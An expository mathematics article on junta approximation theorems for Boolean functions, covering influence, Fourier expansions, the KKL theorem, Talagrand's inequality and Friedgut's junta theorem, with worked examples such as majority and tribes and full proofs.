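# Junta approximation theorems for Boolean functions of low total influence

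## Boolean functions, influence and juntas

Junta approximation theorems belong to the analysis of Boolean functions, the area of mathematics and theoretical computer science that studies functions with many on/off inputs and one on/off output. They address whether a behaviour that rarely changes when a single feature is switched depends on only a few features. The behaviour might be the outcome of an election, with the votes as features, or something a neural network does, in which case a positive answer would matter to anyone who hopes to enumerate the network's features for safety. Kelman, Kindler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?*, describe characterising functions with small total influence as perhaps the most basic non-trivial question in the field. The main answers come from Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial (1988), Ehud Friedgut (1998)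 and Jean Bourgain (1999 and 2002).

### Influence, juntas and closeness

A Boolean function is a map $f$ from $\{-1,1\}^n$ to $\{-1,1\}$. It has $n$ input bits, or variables, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each equal to $-1$ or $1$, and one output bit of the same kind. The default input distribution is uniform, meaning that every bit is an independent fair coin toss. The influence of variable $i$ is the probability that flipping $x_i$ alone changes the output:

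$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]=\Pr_x\big[f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big],$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. The total influence $I[f]$ is the sum of all $n$ influences. It equals the average, over all inputs, of the number of single flips that change the output, and for this reason many authors call it average sensitivity. There is also a geometric reading. Take the inputs as the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one bit; then $I[f]/n$ is the fraction of edges whose two ends have different outputs.

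The idea of influence predates its use in computer science. According to the standard textbook, O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014), the geneticist Lionel Penrose introduced it in 1946 and the lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965. Banzhaf sued the board of Nassau County, New York, after proving that its voting system gave some towns no influence. The system had six votes with weights 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, and a threshold of 58. Any two of the three largest votes total at least 59, while any one of them plus the three smallest totals at most 56. A majority of the three largest voters therefore always decided the outcome, and the other three could never change it.

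A $k$-junta is a function that depends on at most $k$ of its variables. Banzhaf's example, the Nassau County rule, is a 3-junta on six variables. Two functions are $\varepsilon$-close if they differ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A junta approximation theorem shows that $f$ is $\varepsilon$-close to some $k$-junta, ideally with a $k$ that does not grow with $n$. *Optimal Quantum Junta Testing* (Bao, Gao and Yao, 2026) uses both definitions to work out how many queries a quantum computer needs to tell a $k$-junta from a function that is far from every $k$-junta.

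One more quantity is necessary, because a function can have low influence for a dull reason, namely that it is almost constant. The AND of 20 bits has total influence $20\cdot 2^{-19}$, about 0.00004, and it agrees with a constant on all but one of its roughly one million inputs. The variance measures how far $f$ is from this situation:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f]=1-\mathbb{E}[f]^2=4\Pr[f=1]\Pr[f=-1].$$

The variance is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a balanced function, which takes each value on half of the inputs. The interesting case is a function with low total influence and variance well away from 0.

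### Dictators, parities and majorities

A dictator is a function whose output is one of its inputs, $f(x)=x_i$. That variable has influence 1 and the others have influence 0, so the total influence is 1. The parity function, $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$, has total influence $n$, the largest possible value, because flipping any variable always changes the output. A $k$-junta has total influence at most $k$, since at most $k$ variables have any influence and none has more than 1. A function that depends on few variables therefore has low total influence. The theorems concern the reverse direction, which is much harder.

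Majority is the example to keep in mind. For odd $n$, a voter's bit matters exactly when the other $n-1$ votes tie. With 15 voters the chance of a tie among the other 14 is

$$\binom{14}{7}2^{-14}=\frac{3432}{16384}\approx 0.209,$$

and the total influence is $15\times 0.209\approx 3.14$. For general $n$, Stirling's formula gives about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ per voter and about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ in total, which for $n=15$ is 3.09. O'Donnell shows that no monotone function on an odd number of bits has a larger total influence than majority (in a monotone function, raising an input from $-1$ to $1$ never lowers the output).

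The total influence of majority on 15 voters, 3.14, is close to that of parity on three bits, yet all 15 voters count equally, so no small subset contains all the voters that matter. With a million and one voters, each influence is about 0.0008. A single flip then rarely changes the outcome, but the function still depends equally on every vote. Small individual influences therefore don't imply that a function depends on only a few variables. Majority is consistent with the junta theorems because its total influence keeps growing with $n$, reaching about 800 for a million voters.

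Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use average sensitivity to study which functions a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, learns easily. They compare the same examples, namely parity (average sensitivity $n$), majority (of order $\sqrt n$) and the function that returns the first bit (average sensitivity $1$).

### The Fourier expansion

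Most proofs in the subject begin by writing $f$ as a polynomial. For the maximum of two bits, which is $-1$ only when both bits are $-1$, the polynomial is

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_1x_2,$$

as one can check on the four inputs. For the majority of three bits it is

$$\mathrm{Maj}_3(x)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3.$$

Every function on the cube has exactly one expansion of this kind, with one term for each subset $S$ of the variables:

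$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x).$$

Here $\chi_S(x)$ is the parity of the variables in $S$, meaning the product of their values (or 1 if $S$ is empty). The number $\hat f(S)$ is the Fourier coefficient of $f$ on $S$, and its square is the Fourier weight on $S$.

The expansion is useful because different parities are orthogonal. In a product $\chi_S\chi_T$ every variable common to both sets appears squared and drops out, since $x_i^2=1$. What remains is the parity of the variables that lie in exactly one of the two sets, and a parity of one or more fair coins averages to 0. Hence $\hat f(S)$ is the average of $f(x)\chi_S(x)$. Squaring the expansion and averaging over inputs leaves only the squared terms, so that

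$$\sum_S\hat f(S)^2=\mathbb{E}[f^2]=1.$$

This is Parseval's theorem. Both polynomials above have four coefficients of size $\tfrac12$, and so four weights of $\tfrac14$. The coefficient on the empty set is the mean of $f$, so the variance is the total weight on the non-empty sets. For the maximum of two bits that weight is $\tfrac34$, which matches $4\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14$.

Influences come out of the same coefficients. Let $D_if(x)$ be half the difference between $f$ with $x_i=1$ and $f$ with $x_i=-1$. This is $\pm1$ when flipping $x_i$ changes the output and 0 when it does not, so $\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]$ is the average of $(D_if)^2$. Applied to the polynomial, $D_i$ works like a derivative: it deletes every term without $x_i$ and strips $x_i$ from the others. Parseval's theorem for $D_if$ then gives

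$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]=\sum_{S\ni i}\hat f(S)^2,$$

and summing over $i$ counts each set once for every variable in it:

$$I[f]=\sum_S|S|\,\hat f(S)^2.$$

In $\mathrm{Maj}_3$, each variable lies in one single-variable set and in the triple, so its influence is $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. The total is $\tfrac32$. Because the weights of a Boolean function add up to 1, they also form a probability distribution on sets of variables, and total influence is the expected size of a set drawn from it. (The quantum algorithms of Bao and colleagues really do draw sets with these probabilities.)

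Constant factors in these formulas vary from paper to paper, partly because papers use different output values. If the outputs are 0 and 1 instead of $-1$ and $1$, every coefficient except the one on the empty set is halved and sums of their squares fall to a quarter, but the probability that a flip changes the output stays the same. Kelman and colleagues use outputs in $\{0,1\}$ and both versions of influence, and they note the factor of 4 between them; lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare mention the same factor. Hahn and Rofin include a factor of $\tfrac14$ in their definition so that the count is correct for outputs of $\pm1$. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026), which treats a bound on total influence as a weaker substitute for dependence on few variables, uses inputs in $\{0,1\}$ and a difference operator without the factor $\tfrac12$. Constants also vary because some authors re-draw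 a bit at random instead of flipping it. A re-drawn fair bit keeps its old value half of the time, so the output changes with half the probability.

### Two inequalities

Both of the elementary facts that the later proofs rely on follow from comparing sums of weights. The variance counts the weight on every non-empty set once, and total influence counts it $|S|$ times. Since $|S|\geq 1$ for these sets,

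$$\mathrm{Var}[f]\leq I[f].$$

This is the Poincaré inequality. Equality holds only if all the weight lies on the empty set and on single variables, and the only such Boolean functions are constants, dictators and negated dictators.

The inequality $\mathrm{Var}[f]\leq I[f]$ already implies a very weak junta theorem. If $f$ takes its rarer value on a fraction $\delta\leq\tfrac12$ of inputs, then $\mathrm{Var}[f]=4\delta(1-\delta)\geq 2\delta$, and so $\delta\leq I[f]/2$. A function with total influence 0.02 therefore differs from a constant, which is a 0-junta, on at most 1% of inputs. The inequality also shows that some variable has influence at least $\mathrm{Var}[f]/n$, because the $n$ influences add up to at least the variance. When $\delta$ is small, the inequality $I[f]\geq 2\delta\log_2(1/\delta)$ is sharper, and the AND function attains equality.

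The other fact limits the weight on large sets. Sets of size $k$ or more contribute at least $k$ times their weight to the total influence, so

$$\sum_{|S|\geq k}\hat f(S)^2\leq\frac{I[f]}{k}.$$

A function with total influence 3 has at most 1% of its weight on sets of 300 or more variables, whether $n$ is a thousand or a billion. Low total influence thus makes $f$ nearly a polynomial of low degree. The implication does not run backwards, and majority is again the example. O'Donnell shows that, once $n$ is large enough, majority has at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its weight on sets larger than $9/\varepsilon^2$, a cutoff that does not depend on $n$, even though its total influence grows like $\sqrt n$. (His derivation goes through noise stability, the degree to which an output survives small random errors in the input, which returns with Bourgain's theorem of 2002.)

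If $f$ has no weight on sets larger than $k$, for some $k\geq1$, then $f$ is exactly a junta. Each $D_if$ is a polynomial of degree at most $k-1$, and a non-zero polynomial of degree $d$ on the cube is non-zero on at least a fraction $2^{-d}$ of inputs. Every variable that $f$ depends on therefore has influence at least $2^{1-k}$. The total influence is at most $k$, by the formula above, so $f$ depends on at most $k2^{k-1}$ variables. For $k=3$ the limit is 12, however large $n$ is.

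The argument fails once larger sets carry a little weight. A variable that matters then has no minimum influence, and a function might have thousands of variables with tiny influences.

### The cost of leaving a variable out

Any function $g$ that does not depend on $x_i$ differs from $f$ on at least a fraction $\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]/2$ of inputs. This is because $g$ has the same value on two inputs that differ only in $x_i$, so whenever $f$ has different values on them, $g$ is wrong on one of the two. A junta that is $\varepsilon$-close to $f$ must therefore include every variable with influence above $2\varepsilon$. For example, the best approximation to the majority of 15 bits that uses only 14 of them is wrong on 10.5% of inputs, because those 14 bits are evenly split 20.9% of the time and any guess is then wrong in half of the cases.

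In the other direction, keep a set $T$ of variables and drop the rest. For each setting of the variables in $T$, let $g$ output whichever value $f$ takes more often over the dropped ones. If $f$ equals 1 with probability $p$ at that setting, $g$ errs there with probability $\min(p,1-p)$. This is at most $2p(1-p)$, half the variance that the dropped variables still cause. On average over the settings, that remaining variance equals the Fourier weight on sets not contained in $T$. Each of these sets includes a dropped variable, and so

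$$\Pr[f\neq g]\;\leq\;\tfrac12\sum_{S\not\subseteq T}\hat f(S)^2\;\leq\;\tfrac12\sum_{i\notin T}\mathrm{Inf}_i[f].$$

Bao and colleagues use a relation of this type in their test: if $f$ is at distance at least $\varepsilon$ from every $k$-junta, then for every set $T$ of $k$ variables, the weight on sets not contained in $T$ is at least a constant times $\varepsilon$.

The last bound works well when the dropped influences have a small sum, which is a much stronger condition than each being small. A function of 10,000 variables with influence 0.001 each has total influence only 10. Dropping any one variable causes errors on at most 0.05% of inputs, but the bound for dropping all of them is 500%, which is vacuous. The two inequalities do not rule out such a function, since the Poincaré inequality requires only one variable with influence at least $1/10{,}000$.

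## The KKL theorem of 1988 and its proof

Functions of 10,000 variables with every influence below 0.001 exist, and the standard example comes from a problem about coin tossing. Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, studied how $n$ people can jointly produce a random bit when some of them may cheat. In the simplest scheme, everyone submits a bit, and a fixed Boolean function $f$ turns the $n$ bits into one. If person $i$ cheats by seeing the other bits before choosing his own, he can control the result with probability $\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]$, so a good scheme keeps every influence small. Game theorists call these probabilities Banzhaf values, hence the paper's title.

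Each variable of majority has influence of order $1/\sqrt n$, much less than the influence of 1 that a dictator has. Ben-Or and Linial's problem is whether every influence of a balanced function can be of order $1/n$, the smallest order the Poincaré inequality allows for the largest influence.

### The tribes function

Divide the voters into disjoint tribes of equal size. The outcome is 1 if at least one tribe votes 1 unanimously, and $-1$ otherwise. With five tribes of three voters, a given tribe is unanimous for 1 with probability $\tfrac18$, so the outcome is $-1$ with probability $(7/8)^5\approx0.513$ and the function is almost balanced. A voter's bit matters when the two other members of the tribe both vote 1 and none of the other four tribes is unanimous for 1. This has probability

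$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac78\right)^4\approx0.147,$$

and the total influence is $15\times0.147\approx2.2$. Majority on 15 voters has 0.209 and 3.14.

The advantage grows with $n$. With $b$ members per tribe, a nearly balanced function needs about $2^b\ln2$ tribes, which gives $n\approx b\,2^b\ln 2$ voters. Each influence is then about $2^{-b}$, or roughly $(\ln n)/n$, and the total is about $\ln n$. For example, a thousand tribes of ten give each of the 10,000 voters an influence of 0.00074, for a total influence of 7.4, and the function equals 1 on 62% of inputs. Under majority rule, the same number of voters would have an influence of about 0.008 each and 80 in total.

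Ben-Or and Linial found no balanced function whose maximum influence is smaller than that of tribes by more than a constant factor, and conjectured that none exists. Noga Alon, and separately Chor and Gereb-Graus, improved the $1/n$ bound. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved the conjecture in 1988 in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*.

### Two forms of the theorem

The KKL theorem gives an absolute constant $c>0$ such that every Boolean function on $n$ variables has a variable $i$ with

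$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]\;\geq\;c\,\mathrm{Var}[f]\,\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

(Logarithms without a base are to base 2 here.) The answer to Ben-Or and Linial's problem is therefore no. Kahn and colleagues proved slightly more. If $f$ takes its rarer value on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the squares of the influences sum to at least a constant times $p^2(\log n)^2/n$, so the largest square is at least $1/n$ of that. *The influence of variables in product spaces* extends the theorem to variables that take values in any probability space.

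A second form does not mention $n$. For some absolute constant $K$, every non-constant Boolean function has a variable with

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]\;\geq\;2^{-K\,I[f]/\mathrm{Var}[f]}.$$

For a balanced function with total influence 3, this bound is a positive constant that does not depend on $n$. The exponential cannot be made much larger, because the influences of the tribes function are close to $e^{-I}$. For the thousand tribes of ten, $I$ is about 7.4 and $e^{-I}$ is about 0.0006.

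Kelman, Khot and colleagues, in *Theorems of KKL, Friedgut, and Talagrand via Random Restrictions and Log-Sobolev Inequality* (2020), derive the first form from the second by splitting into two cases. If $I[f]>\frac{\log n}{2K}\mathrm{Var}[f]$, the average influence $I[f]/n$ satisfies the first form's bound with $c=1/(2K)$. Otherwise $K\,I[f]/\mathrm{Var}[f]$ is at most $\tfrac12\log n$, and the second form gives a variable with influence at least $2^{-(\log n)/2}=1/\sqrt n$, far more than $(\log n)/n$. The same calculation shows that once the total influence of a balanced function exceeds a large enough multiple of $\log n$, the average influence alone gives a better bound than the second form.

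The theorem also limits how well a voting scheme can resist a coalition. For a monotone function, bribing the most influential voter to vote 1 raises the probability of the outcome 1 by half that voter's influence, which is at least of order $(\log n)/n$ while both outcomes remain reasonably likely. Repeating this with the function that remains for the other voters raises the probability to, say, 99% after at most order $n/\log n$ bribes. For majority, bribing a constant multiple of $\sqrt n$ voters is enough.

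One outcome of the tribes function is much easier to force than the other. In the example with 10,000 voters, ten bribes in a single tribe force the outcome 1, while forcing $-1$ takes one bribe in each of the thousand tribes. Kahn and colleagues left open whether some coalition of about $n^\beta$ voters, with a fixed $\beta<1$, can always control at least one of the two outcomes. A later function by Ajtai and Linial rules this out. According to the lecture notes *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025), biasing this function takes at least on the order of $n/(\log n)^2$ bribes, and nobody knows whether a more robust function exists.

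### Rarely non-zero functions have little low-degree weight

The proof depends on one fact about functions that are usually 0. Let $g$ take values in $\{-1,0,1\}$ and be non-zero on a fraction $t$ of inputs. Its total Fourier weight is $\mathbb E[g^2]=t$, by Parseval's theorem. The weight that $g$ can have on sets of at most $d$ variables is much smaller than this when $t$ is small:

$$\sum_{|S|\leq d}\hat g(S)^2\;\leq\;3^d\,t^{3/2}.$$

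If a function is non-zero on a fraction $t$ of inputs, the share of its total weight on sets of up to $d$ variables is at most $3^d\sqrt t$. For example, a function that is non-zero on one input in a million has at most 2.7% of its weight on sets of up to three variables.

For example, let $g$ be 1 when 20 given bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. It is the product of the 20 factors $(1+x_i)/2$. Expanding the product gives each of the 1,048,576 subsets of these bits the same coefficient, $2^{-20}$. Only 1,351 of the subsets have three or fewer members, so they carry 0.13% of the weight and larger sets carry the rest.

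The general reason is that a polynomial of low degree cannot have tall, narrow spikes. If its values are large somewhere, they must be sizeable on a good part of the cube. The hypercontractive inequality, due to Bonami and Beckner, makes this exact. One case of it is enough here: for a polynomial $h$ of degree at most $d$ on the cube,

$$\mathbb E[h^4]\;\leq\;9^d\;\mathbb E[h^2]^2.$$

A function with a narrow spike has a fourth moment much larger than the square of its second moment, and the inequality bounds their ratio by $9^d$.

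This case has a short proof by induction on the number of variables. Constants satisfy the inequality. For the induction step, write $h=x_nq+r$, where $q$ and $r$ do not involve $x_n$ and $q$ has degree at most $d-1$. Let $Q=\mathbb E[q^2]$ and $R=\mathbb E[r^2]$, so that $\mathbb E[h^2]=Q+R$. In the expansion of $h^4$ the terms with an odd power of $x_n$ average to 0, which leaves

$$\mathbb E[h^4]=\mathbb E[q^4]+6\,\mathbb E[q^2r^2]+\mathbb E[r^4].$$

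By induction the first term is at most $9^{d-1}Q^2$ and the last is at most $9^dR^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the middle term by $6\cdot3^{d-1}Q\cdot3^dR=2\cdot9^dQR$. The sum is therefore at most $9^d(Q+R)^2$.

To return to $g$, let $h$ be its low-degree part, meaning the terms of its expansion with at most $d$ variables, and let $w=\mathbb E[h^2]$ be the weight in question. Since different parities are orthogonal, $w$ is also equal to $\mathbb E[gh]$. Hölder's inequality gives

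$$w=\mathbb E[gh]\leq\mathbb E\big[|g|^{4/3}\big]^{3/4}\,\mathbb E[h^4]^{1/4}\leq t^{3/4}\cdot3^{d/2}\sqrt w.$$

The factor $t^{3/4}$ appears because $|g|^{4/3}$ is 1 wherever $g$ is non-zero. Dividing by $\sqrt w$ and squaring gives the claimed bound.

Kahn and colleagues used a smoother version, which multiplies the weight on each set $S$ by $3^{-|S|}$ and has no cutoff at $d$. They arrived at it while studying random walks on the cube. In those terms, it concerns a walk that starts at a random point of a small set $A$, keeps each bit with probability $\tfrac13$ and re-draws it otherwise. If $A$ contains a fraction $t$ of the cube, the walk ends in $A$ with probability at most $\sqrt t$. Weight on small sets of variables would raise this probability, so a small $A$ cannot have much of it. Friedgut (2022), in *KKL's influence on me*, attributes the paper's wide influence to this step, which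 brought hypercontractivity to a question from combinatorics and computer science.

### The proof of the theorem

The functions to which Kahn and colleagues apply the bound are the derivatives $D_if$. Each is a function of this kind with $t=\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]$, so a small influence is exactly what makes $D_if$ rarely non-zero. In terms of the coefficients of $f$, the bound becomes

$$\sum_{S\ni i,\;|S|\leq d}\hat f(S)^2\;\leq\;3^d\,\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^{3/2}.$$

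Let $M$ be the largest influence. Summing over $i$ counts every set $|S|$ times, which is at least once for a non-empty set, so

$$\sum_{1\leq|S|\leq d}\hat f(S)^2\;\leq\;3^d\sum_i\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^{3/2}\;\leq\;3^d\sqrt M\;I[f].$$

Sets with more than $d$ variables have weight at most $I[f]/d$. The two parts together make up the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f]\;\leq\;3^d\sqrt M\,I[f]+\frac{I[f]}{d}.$$

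Now choose $d$ as the first integer that is at least $2I[f]/\mathrm{Var}[f]$. The last term is then at most half of the variance, so the other term must be at least half, and

$$\sqrt M\;\geq\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f]}{2I[f]}\;3^{-d}.$$

Let $r=I[f]/\mathrm{Var}[f]$. Squaring gives $M\geq 81^{-r}/(36r^2)$, which is at least $2^{-12r}$ because $r\geq 1$ by the Poincaré inequality. So the second form of the theorem holds with $K=12$.

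The argument works with any exponent greater than 1 in place of $\tfrac32$. Kindler and Hafets (2008), for instance, use $2^d\,\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^{4/3}$ in *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Functions, and applications in CS* and follow the same steps. With an exponent of 1, the sum would have no factor $\sqrt M$, and the argument would give no lower bound on $M$.

### Talagrand's inequality

Michel Talagrand strengthened the theorem in 1994 with an inequality in which every variable appears:

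$$\sum_i\frac{\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]}{\log(1/\mathrm{Inf}_i[f])}\;\geq\;c\,\mathrm{Var}[f].$$

Without the logarithms this would be the Poincaré inequality. The logarithms reduce the contribution of a variable with influence 0.001 to about a tenth of its influence, and that of a variable with influence 0.000001 to about a twentieth. A function whose variables all have small influence must therefore have a larger total influence.

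The second form of KKL follows from the inequality. If every influence were below $2^{-K I[f]/\mathrm{Var}[f]}$, every logarithm would exceed $K\,I[f]/\mathrm{Var}[f]$, and the left side would be less than $\mathrm{Var}[f]/K$, which contradicts the inequality for large $K$. Tribes functions again show that the order of magnitude is right, since the left side is 0.79 for the 15 voters above and 0.71 for the 10,000.

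Talagrand's inequality gives more information than KKL when a function's influences are unequal. Suppose that a few prominent variables account for half of the required sum $c\,\mathrm{Var}[f]$ and that every other variable has influence at most $\delta$. The other variables must then have total influence at least $\tfrac c2\mathrm{Var}[f]\log(1/\delta)$. KKL gives no information about them, because the prominent variables already satisfy it.

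Recent versions have good constants. Han and Li (2026), in *High-Order Talagrand and Eldan–Gross Inequalities via Besov-Type Variance Functionals*, prove a general inequality that for a single variable at a time becomes

$$\sum_i\frac{\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]}{1+\frac12\ln(1/\mathrm{Inf}_i[f])}\;\geq\;0.844\,\mathrm{Var}[f].$$

A balanced function with total influence 3 therefore has a variable with influence at least 0.006. The proof with $K=12$ gives a lower bound of only $2^{-36}$ for the same function.

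Han and Li also point out that KKL is sharp for tribes but not for majority, where the true influences are larger than the bound by a factor of order $\sqrt n/\log n$. An inequality by Eldan and Gross gives the right order for both functions. Let $s(x)$ be the number of single flips that change the output at the input $x$, so that the total influence is the average of $s$. Eldan and Gross bound the average of $\sqrt s$ from below by a constant times

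$$\mathrm{Var}[f]\,\sqrt{\ln\Big(2+\frac{e}{\sum_i\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^2}\Big)}.$$

For the majority of 15 bits, $s$ is 8 when the vote splits 8 to 7 and 0 otherwise. An 8 to 7 split has probability 0.39, so the average of $\sqrt s$ is 1.11. As $n$ grows, this average stays near 1.13, which is consistent with the bound. The total influence keeps growing.

Other work extends the theorem from the influence of a single variable to the influence of a set of $d$ variables. Tribes functions are then no longer the extreme case, even for $d=2$. *KKL theorem for the influence of a set of variables* (2024) constructs the extreme functions from more tribes, which overlap in at most $d-1$ variables per pair.

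### Proofs by random restriction

Hypercontractivity was so central to the subject that researchers wondered whether the KKL theorem needed it. Kelman and colleagues proved KKL, Talagrand's inequality and Friedgut's junta theorem by a different method, fixing most of the variables at random and examining the remaining function.

Their motivating picture starts with a balanced function $f$ whose influences are all at most $1/\sqrt n$ and whose Fourier weight lies mostly on sets of about $d$ variables. We leave each variable free with probability $1/d$ and set the others by coin tosses. A set of $d$ variables then has exactly one free member with probability at least $1/e$, however large $d$ is, so the remaining function has a fair amount of its weight on single variables. For simplicity, we pretend that the remaining function is always a dictator. Which free variable dictates depends on the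 coin tosses.

Let $A_j$ be the set of coin-toss outcomes for which $x_j$ is the dictator. Flipping $x_j$ changes the output whenever the outcome is in $A_j$, so $A_j$ has probability at most $\mathrm{Inf}_j[f]\leq1/\sqrt n$. The sets $A_j$ therefore divide the cube of coin tosses into many small pieces. Small pieces have large boundaries relative to their size, since the indicator of a piece of probability $\mu$ has total influence at least $2\mu\log(1/\mu)$. Summing this bound over the pieces counts each boundary edge twice, so an average outcome has at least $\tfrac12\log n$ single flips that lead to another piece. Each of these flips replaces one dictator with another, and two different dictators disagree with probability $\tfrac12$. The total influence of $f$ is therefore at least $\tfrac14\log n$.

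In the actual proof the remaining function is rarely a dictator. Kelman and colleagues replace the set $A_j$ with the function $g_j$ that gives the Fourier coefficient of $x_j$ after the restriction, for each outcome of the tosses. They show that the total influences of all the $g_j$ add up to at most that of $f$. To bound each of them from below they use the log-Sobolev inequality, which Leonard Gross proved in 1975 and which holds for every real-valued function on the cube:

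$$\sum_S|S|\,\hat g(S)^2\;\geq\;\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb E[g^2\ln g^2]-\mathbb E[g^2]\ln\mathbb E[g^2]\Big).$$

The right side is large when $g^2$ is concentrated on few inputs, so the inequality extends the rule that small sets have large boundaries for their size to functions that are not 0/1 indicators.

A single restriction rate $1/d$ captures only the weight on sets of between $d$ and $2d$ variables. About $\log\log n$ such ranges cover the relevant sizes, and using only the heaviest one proves KKL with a loss of a factor $\log\log n$. To avoid this loss, Kelman and colleagues split $f$ into one piece for each range and add up the results. Each piece is the difference between two averaged versions of $f$, with different amounts of random noise in the input, which keeps its values between $-1$ and $1$. Cutting the Fourier expansion sharply at $d$ and $2d$ could produce very large values,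 for which the argument fails.

The new proofs avoid using hypercontractivity explicitly, but this saves little logically because the log-Sobolev and hypercontractive inequalities are equivalent. Kelman and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is splitting hairs. Falik and Samorodnitsky had already proved KKL with the log-Sobolev inequality in *Edge-isoperimetric inequalities and influences*, and the survey *Hypercontractivity and its applications* (2011) presents another such proof, by Rossignol. What is new in the recent proofs is their shared argument by random restriction, which also makes it easier to see where the factor $\log n$ comes from.

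### The remaining variables

The KKL theorem guarantees one variable with sizeable influence, but it doesn't imply that the others can be ignored. Let $T$ be the tribes function on 10,000 voters from above, add one more variable $x_0$, and let $f=x_0\,T$. The variable $x_0$ has influence 1, the maximum possible, which more than satisfies both forms of the theorem. The other 10,000 variables have influence only 0.00074 each, yet the best approximation that uses only $x_0$ is wrong on 38% of inputs, because $T$ is $-1$ that often.

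Friedgut identifies this collective effect as the main obstacle to a junta theorem. However, the bound $3^d\,\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^{3/2}$ holds for every variable, and the proof of KKL uses it only to bound the largest influence. Friedgut proved his 1998 junta theorem by applying it to all the variables of small influence at once.

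## Friedgut's junta theorem of 1998 and its proof

Friedgut (1998), in *Boolean Functions With Low Average Sensitivity Depend On Few Coordinates*, showed that the variables of small influence have little effect on the output even when they act together, provided that the threshold for "small" is low enough. The theorem gives an absolute constant $C$ with the following property. Let $f$ be a Boolean function with total influence $I$, and let $0<\varepsilon<1$. Then, under uniform inputs, $f$ is $\varepsilon$-close to a junta on at most

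$$2^{C\,I/\varepsilon}$$

variables. The bound does not involve $n$. Arora and Montgomery (2007), in *Fourier Analysis Continued*, note that Friedgut's paper does not contain the word "junta". It comes from a habit of naming Boolean functions after forms of government, as with "dictator".

The function $x_0T$ is consistent with the theorem, even though no good approximation can leave out all of its weak tribal voters. Together these voters contribute 7.4 to a total influence of 8.4. With a total that large, the threshold in the proof is far below each voter's influence, so the junta includes them all.

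### Two cuts in the Fourier expansion

The proof uses a threshold $\tau$ for influences and a limit $d$ for the size of sets, whose values we choose along the way. Let $J$ be the list of variables with influence at least $\tau$. Each of them takes up at least $\tau$ of the total influence, so $J$ has at most $I/\tau$ members. From the Fourier expansion of $f$, keep only the terms on sets that have at most $d$ variables and lie entirely inside $J$:

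$$p(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq J,\;|S|\leq d}\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x).$$

By Parseval's theorem, the average of $(f-p)^2$ equals the total weight on the sets that this step deletes. These sets are of two kinds.

The terms with more than $d$ variables have total Fourier weight at most $I/d$, as is true for any function with total influence $I$. Choosing $d=2I/\varepsilon$ makes this bound $\varepsilon/2$.

The other deleted sets have at most $d$ variables, but at least one of them is outside $J$. For a single variable $i$, the hypercontractive bound from the proof of KKL limits the weight on sets of this size that contain $i$ to $3^d\,\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^{3/2}$. Adding up over all the variables outside $J$ gives

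$$\sum_{S\not\subseteq J,\;|S|\leq d}\hat f(S)^2\;\leq\;3^d\sum_{i\notin J}\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^{3/2}\;\leq\;3^d\sqrt\tau\sum_{i\notin J}\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]\;\leq\;3^d\sqrt\tau\;I.$$

The second inequality holds because every influence in the sum is below $\tau$. To make the right side equal to $\varepsilon/2$ as well, choose

$$\tau=\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2I\,3^d}\right)^2.$$

The deleted weight is then at most $\varepsilon$ in total.

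The factor $3^d\sqrt\tau$ controls the combined effect of weak variables. The influences outside $J$ may add up to almost $I$, so the elementary bound, which is half their sum, can be useless. Multiplying the sum by $3^d\sqrt\tau$ makes it small no matter how many variables contribute. The hypercontractive bound covers only sets of up to $d$ variables, so the proof must delete the larger sets separately. Low total influence guarantees that these sets have little weight.

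### Rounding to a Boolean function

The polynomial $p$ depends only on the variables in $J$, but its values are real numbers such as 0.8 or $-1.3$. Let $g(x)$ be the sign of $p(x)$, with the value 1 if $p(x)=0$. Wherever $g$ differs from $f$, the value of $p$ is either 0 or on the wrong side of 0, so it is at least 1 away from $f(x)$. Hence

$$\Pr[f\neq g]\;\leq\;\mathbb E\big[(f-p)^2\big]\;\leq\;\varepsilon,$$

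and $g$ is the junta that the theorem promises. Its number of variables is at most

$$|J|\;\leq\;\frac I\tau\;=\;\frac{4I^3}{\varepsilon^2}\;9^{2I/\varepsilon}.$$

This has the form $2^{O(I/\varepsilon)}$. If $I\leq2\varepsilon$, the Poincaré inequality makes $f$ $\varepsilon$-close to a constant. Otherwise, since $\varepsilon<1$, $4I^3/\varepsilon^2$ is at most $4(I/\varepsilon)^3$, and a slightly larger exponential absorbs it.

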